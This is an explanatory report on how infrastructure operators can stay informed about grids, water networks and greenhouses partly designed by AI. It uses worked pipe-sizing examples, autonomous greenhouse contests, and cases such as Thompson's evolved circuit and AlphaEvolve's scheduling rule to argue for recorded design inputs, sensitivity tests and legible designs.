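# Keeping operators informed about infrastructure that AI designs

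## What it means to be informed about a system you did not design

The people who run power grids, water networks and food plants seldom designed them. A consulting engineer sizes the pipes, a planning department chooses the route of a transmission line, a supplier programs the controllers, and operators then run the system for decades. AI has begun to take over parts of the design work, drafting layouts, settings and operating plans or carrying out the studies on which engineers base them. Whether operators still understand the system matters because they have to act when part of it breaks.

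The word "operator" covers both the person on shift and the utility or company that runs the system day to day and is responsible for its safety. One can have knowledge that the other lacks. For example, a utility may have a full set of drawings that nobody on the night shift has opened.

### A burst main in a network that an algorithm sized

Suppose a water main bursts under a street. The operator on duty has to isolate it by closing the valves on either side, so that a crew can dig down and repair the pipe, while keeping as many customers as possible supplied. An algorithm chose the pipe sizes in this network. The utility gave it an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, and a constraint, which is a limit the design must respect. The objective was to minimise construction cost, and the constraint was at least 20 metres of pressure at every tap. (Water engineers measure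 pressure as the height of the column of water it would hold up.) The objective and the constraint are both design inputs, meaning anything people give the designing AI that shapes its output. The data, the scenarios and the catalogue of available pipes are also design inputs.

Before touching a valve, the operator needs to know what the system is doing now: which valves are open, which way the water is flowing, how full the reservoir is, and who is drawing water from the damaged stretch. Gauges and a good map show most of this.

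The operator also needs to know how the network will respond when the valves close, and no gauge shows that in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that two equal mains feed the district from a reservoir that provides 40 metres of pressure, and that friction in the pipes uses up 18 metres on a normal day. Customers get the remaining 22 metres, just above the limit. With one main shut, the other has to carry twice its usual flow to meet normal demand. Under the Hazen–Williams formula, a standard approximation for water pipes, friction loss grows with the flow raised to the power 1.85, so doubling the flow multiplies the loss by about 3.6, to 65 metres. The reservoir provides only 40, so the taps will run well below their normal rate.

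Being informed also means knowing why the network is designed this way. In the same formula, pressure loss is inversely proportional to the diameter raised to the power 4.87, so slightly wider mains lose much less pressure. Mains 30 per cent wider would lose 5 metres on a normal day and 18 after the burst, and customers would keep their 22 metres. The cheapest design that satisfies the constraint leaves out that extra width unless someone adds "one main out of service" to the scenarios. Researchers have long studied this trade-off between cost and spare capacity, often on a small test network of two loops. An operator who knows that the algorithm only ran with both mains open can tell, without calculating anything, that closing this valve puts the network in a state nobody has checked. Engineers call the record of such reasons and the rejected options the design rationale.

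An operator may know some but not all of three things: the network's present state, how it will respond, and the reasons for its design. Someone with an excellent control-room display may know only the present state. An experienced operator may be able to predict the response from twenty years of bursts without knowing why the mains are narrow, which works well enough until someone changes the network and the old experience no longer applies.

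The two-main district is a legible design, meaning that a trained person can follow and predict how it works without AI help, in this case with a few lines of arithmetic. An opaque design is one that people can test but that no available person can explain. Size alone can make a legible network opaque. The same formula holds in every pipe of a city's network, but nobody can keep track of thousands of pipes at once. The definition specifies an available person because a consultant who understands the design but left in March can't help the operator at the valve.

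Operators' ignorance about their systems did not begin with AI, so a fair comparison has to start from what they know about systems designed by people. In many parts of Germany, NS Energy reports, the companies that run local distribution grids often know very little about the present state of individual lines because they lack the measuring equipment. Knowledge of how a grid would respond to different conditions is also limited. Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, told a summit in July 2026 that a grid's plausible futures can run into the billions and that operators study a handful. "Today, we only analyze a few, which is crazy," POWER Magazine quotes him as saying. Hamann was presenting his own remedy, which gave him a motive to make current practice look bad, but grid planners do not dispute the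 mismatch between the number of possible cases and the number studied.

### What AI designs and plans in 2026

The power industry offers the best view of current practice, through the connection study (or interconnection study). Before a new power station or a very large consumer joins the grid, someone has to work out whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and which ones need strengthening. Control room operators then run a grid built on the study's findings and on whatever it assumed.

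Until this year, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, studied large consumers' requests to connect one at a time. By the time it completed a study, other companies had applied and the result might no longer hold, so the planners had to start again. Jeff Billo, who heads the work at ERCOT, called this a "study doom loop", according to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). The reasons behind a connection can therefore become outdated before anyone builds it. On June 18, 2026, the state's regulator approved a method that puts all qualified projects of 75 megawatts or more into a single study. ERCOT was then tracking more than 438,000 megawatts of such requests, nearly 89 per cent of them from data centres, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s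 Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

Numbers like these make AI attractive, but ERCOT has moved slowly. In August 2025, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) described two machine-learning tools in service, which forecast the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, and a third in development to catch errors in market prices. None of the three was for connection studies. The closest item on ERCOT's list of possible uses was the calculation that finds an efficient way to run the grid while keeping it secure against failures, which takes so long that ERCOT limits how much it studies in real time. A technology roadmap from ERCOT (2025) includes machine learning for a related calculation, and *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working together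 on machine learning that could help with connection planning. These efforts are preparation and do not mean that AI has planned the Texas grid.

On July 22, 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science. Several of them are aimed at the grid. Hamann's teams have trained models on voltages, power and frequency instead of text. Such a model learns from many examples how a grid's layout and demand relate to its flows. It then estimates the result for a new case directly, instead of solving the physics from scratch each time as conventional software does. Hamann said that studies that take months or years could run "literally in minutes", with speedups of up to a thousandfold. He made that claim in a keynote, and POWER Magazine notes that nearly every award is a Phase I effort, meant to test whether an approach works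 at all.

One of the projects would affect control-room work more directly. Siemens Energy, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission, plans a tool that proposes which grid components to switch to relieve congestion, and ranks the options by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences. Operators would review each recommendation before anyone acted on it. Even so, a grid whose layout changes whenever switching relieves a line is harder for operators to keep track of than one with a fixed layout, and reviewing a ranked list is different from working out the options themselves.

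Utilities already use AI for simpler parts of the job. At Duke Energy, a large American utility, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) prepare the data for connection studies and run parts of the workflow. According to the supplier, Amazon Web Services, this cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours (T&D World, *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*). Conventional simulation software still does the modelling, so an engineer who doubts a result can rerun it and trace it. That makes the results easier to understand than those of a learned model that produces the flows itself, a difference obscured by headlines about "AI connection studies".

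Suppliers also tend to claim more for their systems than their customers do. In April 2025 the general manager of Tapestry, a Google venture, told reporters that AI would for the first time "manage the entire energy interconnection queue and process" at PJM, the grid operator for 13 American states and the District of Columbia, according to POWER Magazine. Sixteen months later, PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026) described Tapestry's tool as helping to review large volumes of application data. PJM had 811 applications to screen and will evaluate the tool's effect as the cycle continues. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a system closer to the one Tapestry's manager promised, in which a language model itself directs the simulations that assess a new connection, but it is still a laboratory prototype.

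The examples for water and food are older. The technique in the burst-main case dates from the 1990s. In 1997 Dragan Savic and Godfrey Walters published a method that uses a genetic algorithm to choose pipe diameters that minimize cost. A genetic algorithm is a program that starts from random designs and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. In 2018 Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands ran a contest in which teams grew cucumbers remotely, with algorithms deciding on heating, ventilation and watering. Choosing pipe diameters is design in the strict sense, while the greenhouse algorithms produced an operating plan. These examples don't show how many water utilities or commercial growers rely on such methods in 2026.

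In all the power projects, the AI assists engineers or operators, and people make the decisions. This report has no documented example of a grid, water network or food plant that went into service on an AI's plan with little human work or review. Evidence on what happens to operators' understanding in that situation therefore has to come from aviation, software and ordinary automation.

Still, the line between assistance and acceptance is less clear than the official descriptions suggest. One of Duke Energy's managing directors says its engineers "make all final engineering decisions", but that doesn't establish how much work they do before deciding. During the two weeks of data preparation that the agents now save, somebody used to go through the grid model line by line and notice oddities in it. Amazon Web Services also says that demand for studies is outpacing the supply of qualified engineers.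 If the time saved goes into review, as Duke Energy intends, understanding may improve. If it goes into more studies per engineer, engineers can end up simply accepting the agents' work, even if the written procedure stays the same.

### How operators lose their understanding

Understanding goes missing in four ways, and a single system can suffer from all of them.

- Nobody tells the operators. A contractor hands over the pipe diameters and keeps the list of scenarios that the algorithm ran.
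- There is too much to read. A planning team receives ten thousand simulated failures on a Monday and has to approve the plan by Friday.
- The design is too strange to follow. A pumping schedule cuts the electricity bill every night, and no engineer at the utility can say why it starts the pumps in that order.
- People forget. The planner who knew why the second main is narrow retires, and her successor learns to run the network without ever needing the reason, until the burst.

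These problems are worth distinguishing because solving one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A contract that obliges the supplier to disclose everything stops it from withholding information, but gives operators more to read. A good summary reduces the reading, but operators still won't understand a design that nobody can explain. Training gives operators knowledge at handover, but that knowledge fades, as do the skills they stop using.

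ERCOT says it has adopted AI models slowly partly because they are hard to interpret, and it sees some promise in explainable AI, a family of techniques for showing how a model reached its output. One of them, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. Another finds the change in the inputs that would have altered the answer. An operator using a demand forecast may need only this kind of explanation, such as that tomorrow's figure is high mainly because of the heat. It is less adequate for a design, because a list of influential inputs does not show which alternatives the algorithm discarded or which failures nobody asked it to consider. The operator at the burst main needed that information. ERCOT also says it has hired and trained people for their knowledge of power systems and that few of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning tools,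 so an explanation written for a data scientist will not inform them.

### Three answers

Some engineers and utilities expect existing engineering practice to keep operators informed. Utilities already have reviews, signatures, manuals and training for designs their operators did not draw up, and on this view an AI's draft goes through the same process as a consultant's.

Others hold that operators lose their understanding of a system unless they are given time to maintain it. Reading, questioning and practising take up the staff hours that the AI was supposed to save, so they are the obvious activities to cut when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

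The last answer is that an operator doesn't need to know the reasons behind a design that has passed enough tests, just as a bus driver doesn't need to know how the manufacturer chose the size of the axle.

They differ mostly over cases that nobody put on the list. The network with the narrow mains passed every test that its utility set, but a reviewer with the pipe sizes, the scenarios and a free afternoon would probably have caught the omission. Evidence is needed to establish whether such a reviewer exists, has the time, and could still follow the design if it were a hundred times larger.

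## Recording the design inputs and tracing their effects

In the burst-main example, the utility lost its spare capacity because the scenarios given to the algorithm did not include one in which one main is shut. To understand such a design, operators need a list of its inputs and a measure of how strongly each one affected the result. People can read the list even when nobody can explain the design.

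### Design as an optimisation problem

Most automated design minimises f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0. Here x stands for the design choices, such as the diameters of eight pipes, and f(x) is the objective, such as the cost of the pipes. Each g(x) is a constraint, which is negative when the design meets it with room to spare and zero when the design only just complies. If a junction must have at least 30 metres of pressure, g(x) is 30 minus the pressure that the diameters produce there.

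A constraint "binds" when its value is exactly zero. In a least-cost design, at least one constraint nearly always binds. If a network had spare pressure at every junction, making one pipe slightly narrower would save money and still satisfy every constraint, so the network would not be the cheapest. The search continues until no such saving remains. Margin remains only where a constraint requires it or where the catalogue has no slightly smaller pipe.

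Engineers who size pipes by hand leave margins partly out of habit. They round up to the next diameter, or lay a wide second main because the neighbouring town has one. Some of these habits protect customers against events that no written requirement covers. An optimiser works only from what people give it, so they now have to include that protection in the constraints or the objective. If they don't, the design will leave it out, saving roughly what it would have cost, and the operator will find out only when a main bursts.

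### A network with two loops

*Design of Optimal Water Distribution Systems* (Alperovits and Shamir, 1977) contains a small worked example that researchers have used ever since to test new methods. A reservoir feeds six junctions, numbered 2 to 7, through eight pipes of 1,000 metres each. Customers draw 1,120 cubic metres an hour in total, and every junction must have at least 30 metres of pressure. The price of pipe rises steeply with width. A metre of 1-inch pipe costs 2 units, a metre of 10-inch pipe costs 32, and a metre of 24-inch pipe costs 550. With 14 possible sizes for each pipe, there are about 1.5 billion possible networks.

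The 1977 program found a design costing 479,525 units, but it allowed a pipe to change diameter partway along its length, which builders rarely do. Savic and Walters's genetic algorithm used one diameter per pipe and found a design costing 419,000. Suribabu, in *Differential evolution algorithm for optimal design of water distribution networks*, found the same answer with a related method that creates new candidates from the differences between old ones. Only 120 of his 300 runs found it, so a utility that runs such a program once may well pay for a more expensive network than it needs. Engineers still apply these methods to real towns, as Flores-García (2025) did for the drinking-water network of Tarapoto, Peru, in *Application of a genetic algorithm for the optimal pipe diameter calculation*.

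The table gives the 419,000 design, along with a second set of sizes that comes up below.

| Pipe | Connects | Least-cost size (inches) | Size that allows for a burst (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reservoir to 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 16 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 to 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 7 | 3 to 5 | 10 | 18 |
| 8 | 5 to 7 | 1 | 14 |
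| Total cost | | 419,000 | 870,000 |

The drawing of this network shows two loops, with two routes for water to reach every junction beyond junction 2. An operator with only the drawing would reasonably expect to be able to shut one pipe and supply customers from the other side.

Pipe 8, at 1 inch, is too narrow to replace pipe 6. Under the Hazen–Williams formula, flow at a given loss per metre varies with diameter to the power 2.63 (the ratio of the formula's two exponents, 4.87 and 1.85), so a 1-inch pipe carries about 1/427 as much as a 10-inch pipe. In normal running, pipe 8 carries roughly 0.6 cubic metres an hour out of a total of 1,120. If a crew shuts pipe 6, junction 7 needs 200 cubic metres an hour through pipe 8 but would get about one, even if the pressure at its taps fell to zero.

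Pipe 4, at 4 inches, is little better and carries about 33 cubic metres an hour. Without those two thin pipes, the network would be two branches, one running from junction 2 through 3 to 5 and the other through 4 and 6 to 7.

Alperovits and Shamir, who invented the example, anticipated this result in 1977. In their experience, a network designed for a single pattern of demand always became branched unless the engineer set a minimum diameter, and then some pipes stayed at that minimum. They wrote that forcing loops onto the plan "is not a satisfactory way of defining reliability", and wanted a definition based on how the network performs in specified emergencies. Leaving bursts out of the inputs today repeats an omission they had already pointed out.

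### Adding a burst to the constraints

A burst constraint can require 30 metres of pressure at every junction, with demand at its full level, while each of pipes 2 to 8 is closed in turn. The six pressure constraints then become 48, because each junction has to meet the requirement in normal running and in seven closures.

The sizes in the table's last column pass all 48 when checked by hand with the same formula. They cost 870,000 units, more than twice the original price. A full search might find cheaper sizes that also pass, since nobody has proved that these are the minimum.

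The extra money is spread unevenly across the network. Pipe 8 grows from 1 inch to 14 and pipe 4 from 4 to 16, because they are the cross-links that matter in a burst. Pipe 5 shrinks from 16 inches to 14, because junction 6 can now draw water from both sides. A general safety allowance is a poor substitute for specifying the emergency. Making every pipe in the cheap design one size wider would cost 601,000 units and still leave a 2-inch pipe between junctions 5 and 7.

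No choice of pipe sizes protects against losing pipe 1, the only pipe out of the reservoir. Protection would require a second pipe, which the program cannot add because the layout was fixed before it started. The layout is therefore a design input too, although people seldom think of it as one. Alperovits and Shamir list the fixed layout as a weakness of their method, because the engineer selects it and the program can do little more than shrink parts of it away.

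A utility might decide not to pay the extra 451,000 units. It could accept 15 metres of pressure during a repair, or plan to bring in tankers, and a looser rule of that kind can never cost more than the strict one. Either choice is defensible if someone makes it. But nobody did, because bursts were missing from the inputs, and the operators inherited a network with little spare capacity and no reason for it.

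The example is hypothetical and small. A real town has thousands of pipes, several sources and some old mains that stay in the ground whatever the program recommends, so the doubling in cost will not apply there. A real design will still lose unprotected margin, because that loss follows from the mathematics of finding a minimum.

### A greenhouse run for profit

The first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a cucumber-growing contest in Wageningen in 2018, was a rare case in which professional operators and AI teams worked to the same written objective in identical facilities. Five AI teams each ran a 96-square-metre compartment, and Dutch growers ran a sixth by hand. Net profit counted for 50% of the score, sustainability for 20%, and a jury's assessment of the algorithm for 30%.

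*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning team, Sonoma, assumed more light would mean more cucumbers and focused its algorithms on that. The growers used little lamp light early on because they believed this prepared the plants for autumn. For almost the whole season, they got more cucumber from each unit of light than any team. They also used the least electricity per kilogram, 3.02 kilowatt-hours against Sonoma's 3.59, according to *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* (Hemming, Righini and colleagues, 2020). Sonoma still made more money because the profit formula gave more credit for its larger harvest. The other four teams finished behind the growers.

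Two years later the crop was cherry tomatoes, and all five AI teams made more profit than the growers. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020), in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, report profits of €3.19 to €6.86 per square metre for the teams and €3.10 for the growers. Each team had only one compartment, so the smallest lead, nine cents, could easily be chance, though the winner's lead of €3.76 is harder to dismiss. Every team also kept people involved in its decisions, so the result is little evidence of how algorithms would perform alone.

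One decision by the growers shows how an operator can learn from a written objective. Near the end of the season they doubled the number of stems to eight per square metre, to get two more clusters of fruit from each stem. The harvest went up, but the contest charged €0.0085 per stem per square metre per day for labour, so the extra stems gave the growers the highest labour bill in the contest and lowered their profit. A grower who sees the labour cost of a stem beside the expected harvest can check in a few minutes whether the habit of adding stems is profitable.

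The organisers then learned more by changing one input at a time in a computer model of the greenhouse. Moderate changes to temperature or carbon dioxide supply had little effect on profit, but lighting had a large effect that depended on the week. Around the tenth week after planting, two extra hours of lamp light a day for one week added about €0.10 per square metre to profit. The same hours lost money in the first weeks, because small plants could not use the light, and again towards summer, when sunlight was plentiful and tomatoes were cheap. A grower can remember and apply a rule like that without understanding the winning team's software. However, the simulation left out how light interacts with temperature and carbon dioxide, so the rule needs a trial before anyone relies on it.

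The crop in the 2024 contest was dwarf tomatoes in pots, which shops sell largely for their looks, but the contest's objective left looks out. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers found no unambiguous way to measure looks, so they valued each pot by the weight and quality of its ripe fruit. The score was the profit per pot, divided by the floor area the pot occupied and by the number of days.

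Growers normally move pots apart as the leaves begin to overlap. The winning team, IDEAS, kept its plants close together until late in the season and averaged 39.7 pots per square metre. It made 61 cents per pot after costs, or about €0.34 per square metre per day over 70 days, almost twice the runner-up's profit. The runner-up grew more fruit per pot, 252 grams against 219, but ripe fruit beyond 150 grams per pot earned nothing extra.

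The packed plants stretched towards the light, grew thin, unstable stems and became so entangled that staff struggled to separate them. Like the 1-inch pipe, these defects were outside the objective. Maree and colleagues note that they therefore played little part in the contest, though a commercial grower might have to consider them.

Knowing the objective also helps a grower understand late harvests that might otherwise suggest the algorithms were bad at recognising ripe tomatoes. All six compartments were harvested between 5 and 11 days later than was best, and an earlier date would have raised profit by 17 per cent for the winner and 50 per cent for the runner-up. Under the contest's rules, a plant with less than a third of its fruit red was worth nothing, while each day of delay reduced profit only slightly, so waiting was safer. Maree and colleagues think this may account for the delay,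 although they also point out that a camera looking down on dense leaves cannot see much of the fruit.

The teams did not have to disclose their code, and the organisers worked out the strategies from the climate settings, costs and plant measurements. In Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), Maree suggests that growers may have more room to let go of their standards, for example when electricity is expensive. The contest results support this for fruit yield, but they don't show whether anyone would buy the packed plants for a windowsill, because the objective included no price for that.

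### Listing and testing the inputs

The first step is to list the design inputs: the objective and every price in it, the constraints, the data, the scenarios and the catalogue of parts. Each entry gives the value, who chose it and why, and later becomes part of the written design record. The list should also include any inputs the software supplies by itself, which are easy to miss.

To save computing time, Alperovits and Shamir had their program consider only four or five diameters for each pipe. This shortlist constrained the design, although water customers didn't require it. Alperovits and Shamir therefore checked whether any pipe in the solution consisted entirely of the largest or smallest diameter on its shortlist. If one did, they extended the shortlist and ran the program again. The same check works for any range built into a design tool.

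Historical data can restrict a design in a similar way. In *Adaptive Infrastructure*, Natarajan warns that rare extreme events are underrepresented in the records. A planner who tests a grid only against recorded weather in effect assumes that nothing worse will come. Natarajan also includes cost, resilience and emissions among the objectives that AI could balance when planning new transmission lines. Someone has to decide how much added resilience is worth in money, and the list should include that trade-off and the name of the person who chose it.

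Operators should review the list before the run. They are the people most likely to remember events such as a pump failing during a fire, and each of these can become a scenario. If they review the list only afterwards, the board may already have seen a finished design priced at 419,000. Protection against bursts then looks like an overspend of 451,000, when it should have been a requirement from the start.

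Some operators will ask for protection against everything, which is a reason to show them what each request costs. It also helps to do a rough first run and bring the result to the meeting, because people who would overlook "single demand scenario" in a list of inputs will probably notice a 1-inch pipe among 16-inch ones.

After the run, engineers change the inputs one at a time. The next table shows this for the 419,000 network, again calculated by hand. The roughness coefficient, from the Hazen–Williams formula, is higher for smoother pipes and falls as pipes age.

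| Input | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demand everywhere | 2 per cent higher | Junction 3 drops just below 30 m |
| Roughness coefficient | From 130 to 128 | Junction 3 drops just below 30 m |
| Reservoir level | 0.7 m lower | Junctions 3, 6 and 7 drop just below 30 m |
| Required pressure | From 30 m to 31 m | Some pipes must be wider, for at most 40,000 units more |
| Any one of pipes 2 to 8 | Shut | Sizes costing 870,000 units are enough |
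| Pipe 1 | Shut | No sizes are enough, and the layout must change |

The first three rows are alarming for a design that satisfies every constraint, because nobody can forecast a town's water demand to within 2 per cent. Changing inputs one at a time can also hide problems. Raising demand by 1 per cent leaves every junction above 30 metres, and so does a coefficient of 129, but the two together put junction 3 below the limit. Engineers need to test at least the combinations that are likely to occur, such as growing demand with ageing pipes.

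The last thing to record is which constraints bind and their shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the minimum cost rises when engineers tighten a constraint by one unit. In the 1977 design, pressure is exactly at the 30-metre minimum at three junctions, and the shadow prices there are 638 units per metre at junction 5, 9,770 at junction 6 and 3,210 at junction 7. The other junctions have a shadow price of zero because their pressure is above the minimum. An operator can see from these figures, without following the algebra, that extra pressure costs the most at junction 6, so a promise of better service there needs closer review.

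A shadow price holds only for small changes. Junction 3 in the 1977 design has 30.8 metres of pressure, so raising the required pressure there is free for the first 0.8 metres and may then become costly. The shadow prices also hold only if the flow in each pipe stays the same, and they do not apply to the 419,000 network.

Alperovits and Shamir got their shadow prices as a by-product of linear programming, but genetic algorithms don't produce any. To get an equivalent, engineers raise the required pressure by one metre, to 31, and run the search again. In the 419,000-unit network, widening pipe 1 from 18 inches to 20 gives every junction another 2.7 metres for 40,000 units, so the next metre costs at most 40,000, and a new search might find a cheaper way to get it.

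None of these tests can assess an input that is missing from the list. Sensitivity tests on the 1977 inputs would have shown that junction 6 was expensive, but nothing about bursts. Only people who know how such systems fail can supply the missing input, so software cannot replace the operators' review.

### When the design tool is a language model

A pipe-sizing program has a field for each input. An engineer using a language model may instead type a request such as "find the cheapest network that keeps 30 metres at every junction", and the model then writes and runs the calculation. Grid-Mind, the prototype for grid-connection studies, is a step towards this way of working. The design inputs then include the prompt, the supplier's standing instructions to the model, any documents the model retrieves and the earlier messages in the conversation.

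That one-sentence request leaves out peak demand, the roughness coefficient, the available diameters and any pipe closures, so the model has to fill them in. If it assumes a coefficient of 150, a textbook value for smooth plastic, when the utility's pipes are closer to 130, it will underestimate friction losses by about 23 per cent and recommend pipes that are too narrow. The assumed coefficient may be on one line of a program that nobody opens. Older software also has defaults, but they usually stay the same between projects and appear in a manual.

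Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. The genetic algorithms do too, as Suribabu's 300 runs showed, but his runs all solved the same problem, so an engineer could compare the costs and keep the cheapest valid network. Two runs of a language model may solve different problems. If one run includes a fire-fighting scenario and the next omits it, the second network will probably be cheaper, and choosing the cheapest will favour the network designed without that scenario.

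Writing the problem is best kept separate from solving it. The model drafts the objective, constraints and data in a fixed form, engineers and operators correct the draft, and conventional optimisation software then solves the agreed version. Engineers can also give the model the same request ten times and compare the drafts. Wherever the drafts differ, the request left open a decision that a person should make. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since all ten drafts can share the same omission.

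The utility should keep a written record of the agreed problem, with its objective, constraints and data, as well as the prompt. Suppliers update and withdraw models, so the same prompt may lead to a different calculation next year. The utility will still be able to solve the recorded problem with other software.

### How a missing input shows itself later

Some omissions stay hidden until a burst. Others leave signs in everyday operation, which operators often see before the designers do.

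One sign of a missing design input is equipment that works but doesn't serve its purpose. Alperovits and Shamir observe that storage reservoirs sized by accepted standards often stay at a nearly constant level and do little to balance supply against demand. They also warn that a network designed only for peak hours may have no way to refill its reservoirs at night. An operator would see the reservoir level hardly change, or find it a little lower each morning. In either case, the design inputs probably lacked a low-demand scenario.

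If the night shift overrides the same pump setting in the same direction every week, the staff are probably enforcing a requirement that the objective left out. They may be responding to a noise complaint, or to a valve that sticks when it closes too fast. If operators logged each override with a one-line explanation, an engineer could spot such patterns. Without the explanation, a manager may mistake the overrides for resistance to the new system and forbid them.

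Staff can also violate an assumption unknowingly when they change something that looks unrelated. In the 2024 greenhouse contest, a team called Trigger based its watering on a scale that weighed some of the pots, so the number of pots on the scale was an input to the algorithm. The right number depended on how far apart the plants stood. The greenhouse staff had instructions about this, but to the people moving the pots, the number was a detail of handling. The arrangement led the algorithm to stop watering altogether, and the team had to step in.

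Adding a missing input and running the design again is worthwhile even if nobody intends to replace the installed pipes. In the two-loop network, comparing the old and new sizes would point the operator to pipes 4 and 8. If pipe 6 later bursts, the operator will already know that junction 7 has no useful second supply and can send the tankers there first.

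## Choosing a design that people can read

Several designs can satisfy the same constraints, so the owner still has a choice after the design inputs are agreed. Suribabu's runs on the two-loop network, for example, produced more than one design. When the candidates cost about the same, the owner can choose one that the staff will be able to understand.

Sometimes the design that is easier to read also costs less. The network that costs 419,000 units includes pipe 8, which is 1 inch in diameter, only because the program had to give every pipe in the fixed layout a diameter. Leaving it out would save 2,000 units, and the same hand calculation as before shows that every junction would still have more than 30 metres of pressure. The drawing would then show junction 7 at the end of a single line, so an operator could see that the junction depends entirely on pipe 6.

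An owner who wants a design that people can read usually has to give something up. In the cases that follow, that ranges from nothing, by the designers' own account, to half of the performance.

### A circuit with no readable plan

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes what a search can produce when nobody asks for a readable result. Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of cells that software can rewire, and confined the circuit to a corner of 100 cells. It had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the signal with a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times too fast to time these signals by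 itself.

The algorithm tested 50 candidate circuits per generation on the real chip, spending five seconds on each. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on another project during the run and notes that the experiment used no human time.

Analysing the result did take human time. Thompson first traced every path of wires that could reach the output and deleted everything else, which left about half of the cells and connections. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Some cells proved necessary even though no path of wires connected them to the output. Thompson thought they probably affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit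 diagram.

The fixing procedure also missed a group of cells in one corner of the chip. Fixing any one of them reduced performance too little for the program to detect, but fixing them all made it noticeably worse. Thompson had to take over from the program and watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. An operator who closes one valve at a time to learn how an opaque network works could be misled in the same way.

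Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* also credits Thompson with finding that chips of the same model differ physically. A circuit tuned to the physics of one chip may therefore fail on an apparently identical replacement. That would be a serious defect in a control room, where technicians expect to swap a broken part for a spare.

The circuit had only 100 cells, so its size does not explain why it was hard to understand. Thompson had not designed the search to favour separate modules, and he was not surprised that it produced none. He wanted to see what evolution would produce if it could use the full physical behaviour of silicon, so his result is an extreme case. There are fewer hidden connections for a search to use in pipes and cables, although a pressure surge or a shared power supply can link parts of a plant that look separate on the drawing.

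### A scheduling rule in seven lines

Google's engineers wanted a design they could read. Google assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres, and a machine with no memory left cannot take more work even if most of its processors are idle. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used a system called AlphaEvolve to look for a better way to assign jobs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the next round builds on the best versions.

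According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the rule the system found recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's total computing capacity, a share that would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the rule had already been in use for more than a year.

The rule is seven lines of code. For each machine, it calculates c, the share of the machine's free processors that a job needs, and m, the same share for memory. The machine's score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The scheduler favors the machine with the highest score but also considers other objectives. The table applies the formula to an invented job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory.

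| Machine | Free processors | Free memory (GB) | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| B | 4 | 64 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |

Machine B scores worst because the job would use half of its processors and hardly any of its memory, so the memory might later sit idle. The last two terms of the formula penalise this imbalance. A and C are equally balanced, and A scores best because it is emptier. An engineer who would rather fill one machine before starting on the next can see that the formula does the opposite. The engineer can also see that the formula, as printed, divides by zero if a job requests no memory, and can check whether such jobs exist.

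The code contains no reason for giving the four terms equal weight. Google adopted the formula because it beat the existing rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and later measurements in service agreed with the simulator. The rule is legible because engineers can predict what it will do, but the design rationale is incomplete because they don't know why this formula beat the others.

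Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, but chose the code instead. According to the white paper, the code performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug and predict. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said that a reinforcement-learning agent "might get better results" on this kind of problem, but that nobody would know how to debug it when something broke. If his general point applies here, Google may have given up some capacity to get readable code, contrary to the white paper's account. The white paper does not give the neural network's score, so outsiders cannot work out how much.

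### Explaining a strange design afterwards

An owner might hope to choose the best-performing design and have experts explain it later. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) shows how far that can succeed and how much work it takes. Gravitational-wave detectors use lasers and mirrors to measure minute distortions of space. The physicists set up a template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to 187 adjustable numbers in its smallest version, and let an optimiser search for settings that made the detector more sensitive.

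The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. It produced more than 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the team optimised Voyager's settings for the same task. These designs exist only in simulation.

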